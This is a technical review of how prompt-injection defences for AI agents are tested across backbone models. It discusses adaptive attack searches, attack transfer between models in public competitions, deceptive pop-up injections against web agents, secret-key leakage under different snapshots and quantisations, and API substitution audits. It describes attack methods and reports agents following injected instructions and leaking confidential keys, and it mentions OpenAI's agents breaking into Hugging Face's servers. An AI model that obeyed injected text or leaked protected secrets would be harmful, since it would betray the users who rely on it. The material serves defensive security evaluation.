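The choice of defender changed utility by up to 22 points, while the attack success rate never rose above 2.8%. Security depended slightly on the defender. On SkillInject, five of 180 attacks succeeded with GLM-5.2 and one with each of the others, which could be chance. On SCR-Bench, eight of 667 succeeded with GLM-5.2 and none with the others. If two defenders were equally good, an eight-to-none split between them would occur less than 1% of the time.

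SecureGARD and APEX both kept attack success rates close to zero, while utility varied with the backbone or the defender. Neither comparison tested several backbones with several defenders, so they don't show whether a weaker defender would cause more trouble with a different agent. *APEX* also reports no successful attacks under three methods that refine or disguise injections, but those tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the agent and the defender.

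CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, also kept ASR low across models on *AgentDojo*, while its utility varied. Its utility under attack was 77% with OpenAI's o3 (Narisetty and colleagues), 75% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (*APEX*), and 34% with GPT-4o-mini and 31% with Qwen3.8-Flash (both Xiong and colleagues). ASR was at most 1.1% in all four cases. Differences in set-up may account for some of the gap in utility. CaMeL was less secure on ASB, where the attacker adds their own tools and *APEX* measured an ASR of 13.8%.

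### Rules that a model writes

Developers often describe external enforcement as independent of the backbone, which is true of a fixed rule in code, such as a ban on payments to accounts outside a list. But if a model writes the list from the user's request, the code will also enforce any mistakes the model makes in it.

Progent, a defence of this kind, uses code to check each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes those rules and updates them as tool results arrive. Progent's developers reported that it lowered the attack success rate on *AgentDojo* from 39.9% to 1.0%. Three later papers tested it on the same benchmark with four agent backbones.

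| Agent backbone | Tested by | ASR without Progent | ASR with Progent | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | *APEX* | 17.0% | 0.6% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Narisetty and colleagues | 25.8% | 4.2% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Xiong and colleagues | 27.3% | 10.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Xiong and colleagues | 2.8% | 2.5% | 11% |

Progent's benefit clearly varied, but the table can't show why, because the papers used different selections of tasks and the model that wrote the rules may also have changed. Even between the two backbones that Xiong and colleagues tested, the one on which Progent worked better depended on the benchmark. On ASB, Progent removed 95% of successful attacks on Qwen3.8-Flash and 68% on GPT-4o-mini, but on *AgentDojo* it removed a larger share on GPT-4o-mini.

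Narisetty and colleagues argue that external defences need the same adaptive tests that broke many defences inside the model. They propose a protocol for such tests and report a first run on Progent. Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open-weight model, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved, so that the model would add it to the permitted actions.

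The run used eight user tasks from each of three *AgentDojo* environments and combined them with all the attackers' goals in that environment. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over three repeats.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
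| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the 2.6% mean may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. That mean also includes the workspace environment, where no attack succeeded even without Progent. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one, though both rates were low.

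A weak model may write poor rules, which makes the test harder for Progent, but it may also fail to carry out an attack that the rules allow, which makes it easier. The researchers did not try gradient-based attacks or attacks that use only permitted actions. They describe the result as one small data point. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools based on external enforcement.

With Progent, utility under the standard attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

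### What rules cannot judge

A fixed rule gives a limit on ASR that holds for every backbone. Let p be the share of attacks in a test that need only permitted actions. If all actions pass through the check and the code works correctly, then

R(d, m, a) ≤ p for every backbone m.

Below that limit, ASR depends on how often the backbone follows the attacks that the rules permit. A rule against paying unlisted accounts stops every transfer to a stranger's account, but an attacker could still persuade the agent to pay a listed landlord twice. One backbone may resist that attack better than another. If a model writes the rules, p depends on that model as well.

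*APEX* explicitly excludes harm that falls within what the user has authorised. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to an email using the earlier messages in the thread, an attacker who wrote one of those messages can influence the reply. The agent is allowed to use the messages and send the reply, so the reply does not violate the contract.

Blocking every action that outside text has influenced would also block legitimate work. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to read the number from a tool result, but the user has still authorised the payment. A request to carry out the tasks listed in an email is a harder case, because the user has let someone else's text decide what the agent should do. Some systems ask the user to approve such actions, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who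 receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought.

Rules for actions also don't cover a misleading summary, which can do harm without any tool call. Systems that track where information came from usually trust whatever the user types, so if the user pastes in text from an attacker, they mislabel it from the start.

In these cases, whether an attack succeeds depends largely on the backbone and any guard model used with it. A developer who changes the backbone but keeps the same rules therefore needs to measure utility again and repeat the security tests with attacks that use only permitted actions.

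## Attacks made for one backbone and reused on another

People build a set of attacks by trying many texts on a model and keeping the ones that work. When a developer reuses that set to repeat a security test on a different backbone, a low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the defence is sound, or only that the attacks don't suit the new model.

### Four combinations of attack and backbone

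Let a(m′, d′) stand for a set of attacks that someone found on a source model m′ under defence d′. Using that set to test defence d on backbone m gives

R(d, m, a(m′, d′)).

The attacker may have developed the attack on the backbone under test or on a different model, and against this defence or no defence. The table shows what a low ASR means in each case.

| Source of the attacks | Found with no defence in place | Found against this defence |
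|---|---|---|
| Another backbone | The defence may work, or the attacks may fail on this backbone anyway. This is the weakest evidence. | The defence may work better here than on the source model, or the attacks may depend on a habit of the source model. |
| The backbone under test | The defence stops attacks that work on this backbone, but an attacker who knows the defence may find others. | A search aimed at this exact system failed within its budget. This is the strongest evidence. |

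When reused attacks fail on a new backbone, running them there without the defence helps show whether the defence stopped them. Suppose 100 attacks beat a filter on model A, but only 5 of them beat it on model B. If 80 succeed on B with the filter switched off, the filter protects B from these attacks far better than it protected A. If only 6 do, most of the attacks fail on B even without the filter, so the test shows almost nothing about the filter. Neither result shows how well the filter would stop attacks found by a new search on B.

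Testers can make an attack set less dependent on one source model by choosing attacks that work on several. The b3 benchmark keeps the attacks with the highest average score across seven models, but this can exclude an attack that works very well on one model and badly on the other six.

### New searches against twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks against the defended systems themselves. Their twelve defences comprised three prompt defences, three training methods, four filters and two detectors that rely on a check hidden from the attacker. Most had originally reported an ASR near zero. The group used four kinds of search:

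- optimisation that follows the model's gradients
- reinforcement learning, which updates an attacking model according to its results
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model revises earlier attempts
- a competition with more than 500 human participants

For each defence they picked the kinds they expected to work best, and ASR rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

The paper's most striking figures are for two prompt defences, spotlighting and sandwiching, with ASRs as low as 1% under the static attack from *AgentDojo* and above 95% under the evolutionary search. The results for each backbone, from 80 cases, are more mixed. Each cell shows the static ASR followed by the ASR after the search.

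| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
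| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% success rate comes from spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without spotlighting, the static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time, so spotlighting lowered the rate by at most four percentage points. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered the rate by two. The searched attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the backbones, but their success rates on GPT-5 Mini were 47% and 69%.

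The results for GPT-5 Mini are also a clear example of an attack poorly suited to the model. The static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model. Part of the increase is because the search could make up to 800 attempts per case and needed only one to succeed.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt defences made the models no more robust. Their results on three of the backbones fit this conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting lowered the search's success rate by 28 points, which is more than chance would easily produce in 80 cases. This is not conclusive, because results varied considerably between runs of the search and each case was run only once. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not try one.

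PIGuard had a more consistent effect, lowering the searched rate by 26 to 39 points on all four backbones. This might be expected, since the filter reads text without involving the backbone. PIGuard also lowered utility by 19 to 35 points.

Knowing about the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no description of the defence and in 95% when it had one.

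None of these results measures transfer between backbones, because the search started afresh for each case, defence and backbone, and the researchers did not rerun successful attacks on other models. High success rates therefore show that one search method works on several backbones. They do not show whether a single attack would work on all of them. The paper does not name the backbone in its results for the four defences that the researchers attacked with reinforcement learning (Robust Prompt Optimization, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel).

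The human competition covered more models, and participants attacked each task with and without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of submissions that succeeded was 28.8% without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. On Grok 4, it fell from 10.9% to 2.7% with spotlighting. People wrote different attacks for the two versions of the task, so these rates are not enough to conclude that spotlighting harms Gemini 2.5 Flash and protects Grok 4.

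### Transfer in two public competitions

Public competitions provide better evidence about transfer, because the organisers can collect attacks on many models and rerun them on others. Gray Swan has run two large competitions with government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

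| | Zou and colleagues, July 2025 | Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks kept for later tests | 4,700 | 2,679 |

The two competitions' success rates are not comparable. The first competition included attacks by the user as well as injections in outside material. The second used only injections, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide the attack from the user.

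Zou and colleagues ran their 4,700 attacks on 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attempt, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten. The attacks worked even on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which no participant had targeted because they were not in the competition. Attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and from robust models to less robust ones.

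Attacks that worked on OpenAI's o3 were among the most likely to transfer to other models. This may be because o3 was added to the competition late and participants attacked it with texts that had already worked on other models.

Dziemian and colleagues found that how well attacks transferred depended on which model they were made for. They reran their 2,679 attacks on all 13 of their original models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks found on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. A tester who used the Qwen attacks to evaluate a defence on Opus 4.5 would measure an attack success rate of 0% even if the defence did nothing.

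The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. Selection could produce the same pattern, because only unusually strong attacks enter the Opus group. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the transfer rates.

Attacks did not always succeed again when rerun on their source model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half did. An attack may have succeeded the first time partly by luck, and the organisers ran each one only once per model. Transfer rates should therefore be compared with the rerun success rate on the source model, not with 100%.

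Dziemian and colleagues warn that most attacks in the set were first made against less robust models. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, and fewer attacks had succeeded against the robust models. The set includes 344 attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that succeeded against Opus 4.5. The five models with the most attacks in the set, none of them a Claude or GPT model, account for 54% of it. Dziemian and colleagues give this warning alongside a ranking of attack strategies, but the same imbalance affects the averages for each model.

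The clearest case is Opus 4.5, which had an ASR of 2.5% over the whole set, or about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that participants had found on Opus itself worked again, which accounts for at least 22 of those successes. Attacks found on other models therefore succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time. A set with more attacks found on robust models would probably have given Opus a higher ASR, with no change in the model.

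The attack set also affected the ranking of the less robust models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest ASR in the competition, at 8.5%, but in the rerun its ASR was 45%, below Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

Some attacks needed almost no change to work on many models. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by wording and found five groups that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 near-identical attacks, all from one participant, and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. In the earlier competition, Zou and colleagues found a template that worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

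Templates like these make it likely that an attack on one undefended backbone will work on some others, but they are weaker evidence about defences. In the second competition, the organisers asked providers to switch off their filters. The one model with a published defence trained into it, SecAlign 70B, had no undefended counterpart among the 13 models. Almost all the transfer rates therefore describe R(none, m, a), the case with no defence.

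### Attacks tuned to a defence and moved to another agent

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks made for one backbone on another while keeping the same defence. The study covered agents that click and type on websites for a user. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot of the page, while a browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields.

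The attacks were pop-ups with ordinary wording and a button that led to a harmful download or a page the attacker controlled. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence intervened.

For each type of agent, the researchers made 180 fixed attack pages. They then had a language model revise the pages separately for each defence, with at most ten attempts per page on the defended agent. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B during this search. Averaged over the defences, the revised pages succeeded about 92% of the time on both types of agent.

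Finally, the researchers took the pages that had worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs and tried them without further changes on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, both with the same defence and with none. The table gives results for four defences on the computer-use agent, with the rates without the defence in brackets.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed pages | Qwen, tuned pages | Gemma, reused pages | Muse, reused pages |
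|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B, a page detector | 91.5% (92.0%) | 96.1% | 91.3% (91.3%) | 82.6% (83.1%) |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% (92.0%) | 78.3% | 95.2% (95.2%) | 81.9% (81.9%) |
| DeAction, a guard model for actions | 60.9% (92.0%) | 88.3% | 94.9% (99.6%) | 94.7% (98.3%) |
| ICD, worked examples in the prompt | 36.9% (92.0%) | 69.8% | 92.0% (99.2%) | 82.7% (97.7%) |

The reused pages succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence, on both types of agent and both new backbones. The researchers had dropped pages that failed on Qwen, so these rates are higher than an unselected set would give. But even if every dropped page had failed on the new backbone, no rate would have fallen below 61%.

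Tuning mattered most for SnapGuard, DeAction and ICD, which had stopped many of the fixed pages. WARD-2B had stopped almost none of them. Each search began with the fixed page and ended at the first success, so many of the pages "tuned" to WARD-2B were probably unchanged. Their success on Gemma and Muse is therefore weak evidence that tuning carries over.

SnapGuard did not change the success rate of the reused pages on either new backbone. It reads only screenshots, so a page redesigned to evade it will usually do so whichever model runs the agent. ICD works through the backbone's response to examples. It kept some of its effect, lowering ASR by 15.0 points on Muse and 7.2 on Gemma, although all the pages in this test had succeeded against it on Qwen.

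With WARD-2B, Muse's ASR was 82.6%, compared with 91.3% for Gemma. This difference isn't evidence that WARD-2B suits Muse better, because Muse's undefended ASR was almost as low. Much of the gap came from one pop-up, which offered a browser extension. Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button, and this habit made the attack fail.

Zhang and colleagues did not tune any pages on Gemma or Muse, so nobody knows how much higher the rates would be for attacks made for those backbones. Most rates are already above 80%, so they can't rise much further. All three backbones have between 8 and 30 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the largest closed models.

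### Breaking a defence and confirming one

The claim that a defence keeps attacks below an acceptable rate ε on any backbone can be written as

R(d, m, a) ≤ ε for every backbone m and every attack set a.

One counterexample can refute the claim that a defence works on every backbone, but no number of tests can prove it. Nasr and colleagues hold that this is true even for a single system, because the possible attacks are as open-ended as the possible backbones. The most a test can show in a defence's favour, in their view, is that a serious attempt to break it failed.

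Failed attacks do add some confidence. Suppose a tester picks k backbones at random from all those in use, and the defence holds on each of them. At 95% confidence, the share of backbones on which it fails could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k),

which is 53% for four backbones and 26% for ten. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because testers pick models for convenience and often pick related ones. A defence that "holds" has also held only against the attacks they tried.

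A successful attack disproves the claim that a defence stops every attack, but the defence can still lower ASR. Calling a defence "broken" can also be too general, because its effect can vary by backbone. Spotlighting failed almost completely on three of the backbones that Nasr and colleagues attacked, but on GPT-5 Mini it reduced the number of successful attacks found by their search by more than a third.

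### Weak attacks compared with few backbones

If testers can make only one improvement, Nasr and colleagues would have them use stronger attacks, and their table of seven defences supports this. Replacing the static attack with the search raised ASR by 47 to 98 points on the same backbone. Under the search, changing the backbone moved ASR by 13 to 52 points for the same defence. Changing the attack mattered more on average for every defence, and for six of the seven its smallest effect exceeded the whole range in ASR between backbones.

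Attacks can make this much difference even when they aren't adaptive. Zhang and colleagues also tried an older set of pop-ups that openly state their harmful purpose. WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut the pop-ups' success rate on the browser-use agent from 35.1% to zero. Against the new fixed pages, which nobody had tuned to any defence, the same three allowed 87.0%, 15.9% and 70.4% of attacks, respectively. Short tests can be misleading in the same way, since leak rates in the secret-leak study rose over longer runs.

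The comparison with backbones is less clear-cut than it looks from these numbers. Nasr and colleagues' table has only four backbones, and two of them share most of their training. Strong attacks also push most success rates towards 100%, which leaves little room for backbones to differ. An attack may also be weak only because of the backbone it came from. The attacks found on Qwen3 VL were strong on several models in the second competition but useless on Opus 4.5, so a test of Opus with those attacks would have both faults.

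When a defence claims an ASR near zero, testing it with weak attacks is a bigger problem than testing it on only one backbone, because a determined search on a single backbone can disprove the claim. For a defence that offers only partial protection, the choice of backbone can mislead just as badly as weak attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini, the search reaches ASRs of 47% against spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard, so a developer would find the two practically equal. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same search reaches 99% against spotlighting and 71% against PIGuard.

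## What open-weight and closed backbones each allow a tester to establish

A tester can run a new search for attacks on any backbone they can access, but what they can establish from the result depends on the kind of access they have. Open-weight models give more access, but many products run on closed ones, so researchers often have to choose between the model they can examine most thoroughly and the one people use.

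### Control, observation and repetition

| | Open-weight model on the tester's own computers | Closed model through its provider's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Parameters, numerical precision, software, prompt format and filters; the tester can also retrain the model | The text sent, some settings, and the dated version if the provider offers a choice |
| Observe | Replies, the probability of every possible next word, activations, attention weights and gradients | Replies and, from some providers, a few probabilities |
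| Repeat | The same files, for as long as someone keeps a copy | The same version, for as long as the provider offers it and leaves the rest of the service alone |
| Attack | Gradient search and every method that works through text | Methods that work through text, within the provider's prices and rules |
| Apply the result to | Products that run the same copy in the same way | The service that customers get at the time of the test |

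Outsiders can usually test a training method such as SecAlign, or a detector that reads activations, only on open-weight models. Access to the weights matters less for attacks. Gradient search, the strongest of the attacks on StruQ, needs the weights, but the evolutionary search used by Nasr and colleagues does not.

Downloaded parameters also stay the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists this among the benefits of open weights, since no provider can change or shut down a copy that someone else holds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran early experiments with *AgentDojo* on a closed model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other researchers can repeat those experiments only while that version remains available.

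Open weights don't guarantee a full test. The largest models need more hardware than most research groups have, and TechInformed reports that one evaluation ran only a selection of tests on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 because of its hosting setup. With closed models, the provider's filters can mistake security research for an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that this happened to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, when it investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the company's reverse engineering, so it used open-weight models.

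### Several snapshots under one name

A snapshot is one dated version of a model (b3's "threat snapshots" are a different concept). Several snapshots can share a public name such as GPT-4o, and the provider may change which of them the name refers to.

Evertz and colleagues measured the difference between snapshots with a secret-key game. The system prompt contains a secret key and an instruction to keep it confidential, and an attack succeeds if the key appears in the reply. They made 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, split evenly across 16 types of attack, including prompt injections and jailbreaks. They drew the system prompts from 1,000 variations so that the result would not depend on a single wording.

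| Model | ASR of each snapshot |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023), 16.11% (January 2024) |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023), 8.05% (June 2023) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023), 2.13% (January 2024), 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024), 0.10% (August 2024), 0.20% (November 2024) |

The newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key more than three times as often as the older one, a gap far too large to be chance. Evertz and colleagues call the differences between snapshots of the other models smaller but still notable, but for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, chance could easily produce gaps of this size in 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o's drop from about ten successful attempts to one is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI has since replaced all four models several times, so the experiment shows that the success rate can jump between snapshots with the same model name, but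 not how often this happens now.

Such a jump can reverse the apparent effect of a defence. Suppose a tester measures the baseline while "GPT-3.5 Turbo" means the November snapshot, and the provider then moves the name to the January one. A defence that halves ASR on the January snapshot will bring it down to 8.1%, but the recorded baseline is 4.6%, so the defence seems to help the attacker. The tester can avoid this by requesting one dated snapshot and alternating runs with and without the defence.

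A guard model can change in the same way. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hateful tweets, whose developers had identified their model only as GPT-4. The June 2023 snapshot detected 82% of the hateful tweets, the January 2024 preview detected 41%, and GPT-4.1, which is arguably a separate model, detected 62%. The preview also flagged fewer harmless tweets, because its threshold for labelling a tweet hateful was higher. Detecting hate is a different task from detecting injections, but the threshold of a guard that runs on a closed model could shift similarly without the developer changing any code.

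### Quantised copies of open-weight models

An open-weight model can also exist in many versions under one name, often because of quantisation. Model makers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Quantisation rounds the parameters to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. In a simple scheme, a program takes a block of parameters and divides its range into 2^b evenly spaced levels, where b is the number of bits:

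step = (largest value − smallest value) / (2^b − 1).

Each parameter is then rounded to the nearest level, so the error is at most half a step. For a block that runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the step is about 0.002 at 8 bits and 0.2 at 2 bits, which allow four values. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and less than 2 gigabytes at 2 bits, plus some overhead. Quantisation programs choose blocks and levels differently, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can contain different numbers.

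Evertz and colleagues played the same secret-key game, again with 1,000 attempts each, on copies of three open-weight models. The copies came from two distributions, Ollama and TheBloke.

| Precision | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
| 3-bit | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
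| 4-bit | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5-bit | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6-bit | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
| 8-bit | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Unquantised | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable. This is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's 2-bit copy of Llama 2 had the lowest ASR of all. That copy may not have been secure, because a model too damaged to repeat the key correctly would also get a low ASR. Even light quantisation can change ASR, as Llama 3.1's fell by half between the unquantised and the 8-bit copy.

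The source of the copy mattered as much as the number of bits. At 8 bits, CodeLlama revealed the key in 14% of attempts in one distribution and 63% in the other, although the unquantised copies scored almost the same as each other. For Llama 2, even the unquantised copies differed by more than chance would explain, so software or settings probably affected the results too. The label "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" is therefore not enough to identify which copy was tested.

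These models date from 2023 and 2024. Because the game always included the instruction to keep the key secret, it shows how well one weak prompt defence held on each copy, but not how much the instruction itself helped. More recent evaluations have begun to report numerical precision. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used an 8-bit version of that open-weight model because Z.ai, its developer, seemed to serve the same version to users. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two science and mathematics tests to check that quantisation had not noticeably impaired the model. This checked only the model's ability, and CAISI did not report hijacking rates for the unquantised version.

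### Papers that don't identify their model

*Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz and colleagues, also checked whether the 72 papers it reviewed gave enough detail to identify the models they used. The reviewers looked for a model identifier, a snapshot or repository version, and the level of quantisation. These details were insufficient throughout 53 papers (73.6%) and in part of 9 more (12.5%). This was the most common of the nine pitfalls, and none of those 62 papers discussed it.

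The omission is easier to repair for an open-weight model. Microsoft substantially updated Phi-3-mini without changing its name, but it published benchmark results for both versions and recorded which entry in the file history made the change. Researchers can still download the earlier files. For a closed model, the original researchers may be the only people who know which snapshot they requested, and others can repeat the test only if the provider keeps that snapshot running.

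### Whether an interface serves the model it names

Even a precise model name in a paper identifies only the model the researchers requested, which may not be the one that answered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies interfaces that secretly use a cheaper model than the one they advertise. The substitute may be a quantised copy of the advertised model or a different model. An interface may also send only some requests to the substitute, or detect common benchmark questions and send those to the advertised model.

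Mixed traffic gives an ASR that may describe neither model. If a share q of requests goes to model m₂ and the rest to m₁, the tester measures

(1 − q) × R(d, m₁, a) + q × R(d, m₂, a).

One GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot scored 4.6% and the other 16.1%, so an even mix of the two would score about 10.4%. If the interface detects benchmark attacks, the mix in the test will differ from the mix ordinary customers get.

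When the advertised model is open-weight, an auditor can compare the API's replies with those of an authentic copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this by ranking each API reply among replies from the auditor's own copy. If both come from the same model, each rank should be about equally likely. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on quantised copies, copies with harmful extra training, hidden jailbreak prompts and complete substitutions. They report that it detected these changes better than earlier methods did with the same number of questions. The questions look like ordinary traffic, so they are harder for a dishonest provider to recognise.

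An auditor has no authentic copy of a closed model, so they need another reference. *KBF* (2026) audits relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. It compares the relay with the developer's official interface, using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial interfaces from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an interface with itself. With only 16 comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence).

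The comparison assumes the official interface is correct, so a match can't show that the developer has left its own model unchanged. These audits also don't cover every part of a security test. A relay could pass requests to the right model and still add or remove a filter that reacts only to attacks.

### Government tests of agent hijacking

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has compared open-weight and closed models for agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against agents. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) covers three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared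 with 8% for the American models.

All three DeepSeek models are open-weight, but so is gpt-oss, one of the four American models. The evaluation compares developers from two countries, so its factor of 12 doesn't measure the effect of open weights. Running the weights locally did help to trace the source of censorship. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that censored answers from a local copy appear to come from the model itself, since no outside service filters them.

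The gap was smaller in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The agents worked in a simulated office, where CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks with four attacker goals and three channels: emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the best attack for each model, goal and channel using a separate set of cases, so that a poor match between attack and model would not hide a weakness. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

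CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, with five runs per model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored attacks revealed this difference, since GLM-5.2 would have had a perfect score on public attacks alone. The test covered only one goal and one channel, which is a narrow basis for ranking models.

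CAISI tested the closed models through cloud services with their providers' safeguards on, as the public gets them. It ran the open-weight models from downloaded files with no added safeguards, as a company hosting its own copy might. The comparison is useful to a developer choosing between these set-ups, but some of the closed models' lead may come from those safeguards. CAISI did not use Z.ai's own interface and warns that hosted versions may give different results, especially in security tests.

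### Why "closed models are safer" is hard to test

Closed models led in b3 and generally did better in Gray Swan's tracker, but they tend to differ from open-weight models in more than their added filters. The best closed models are also often newer or more capable than the open-weight models in the same comparison. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models reached closed models' level of cyber ability four to seven months later. Two models released in the same month may therefore differ in ability as well as openness.

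Differences in size can also confound comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, reported on the forum LessWrong making more than 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. Among the first 26 models, every open-weight model was small enough to run on his own computer, while every leading closed model was large. He couldn't tell whether the open models failed because they were open or because they were small, so he added 16 larger models, mostly open-weight.

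Model size was a poor predictor of failure. The open-weight Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, failed 80 of 90 trials, while Gemma 3, with 4 billion, resisted all 90. The 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss each failed 80. In Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 family, the failure rate fell from 94% on the smallest model to 34% on the largest. Fisher ran only six trials per condition on each model and corrected four scoring or design bugs during the study. His planted text was also an obvious test phrase, which a model might recognise. The results are weak evidence for ranking the models, but the differences are large enough to cast doubt on any simple rule about size.

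Closed models also differ greatly from each other. The non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of four closed models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. All four models have closed weights, so the difference must come from something else, such as their developers' training and filters.

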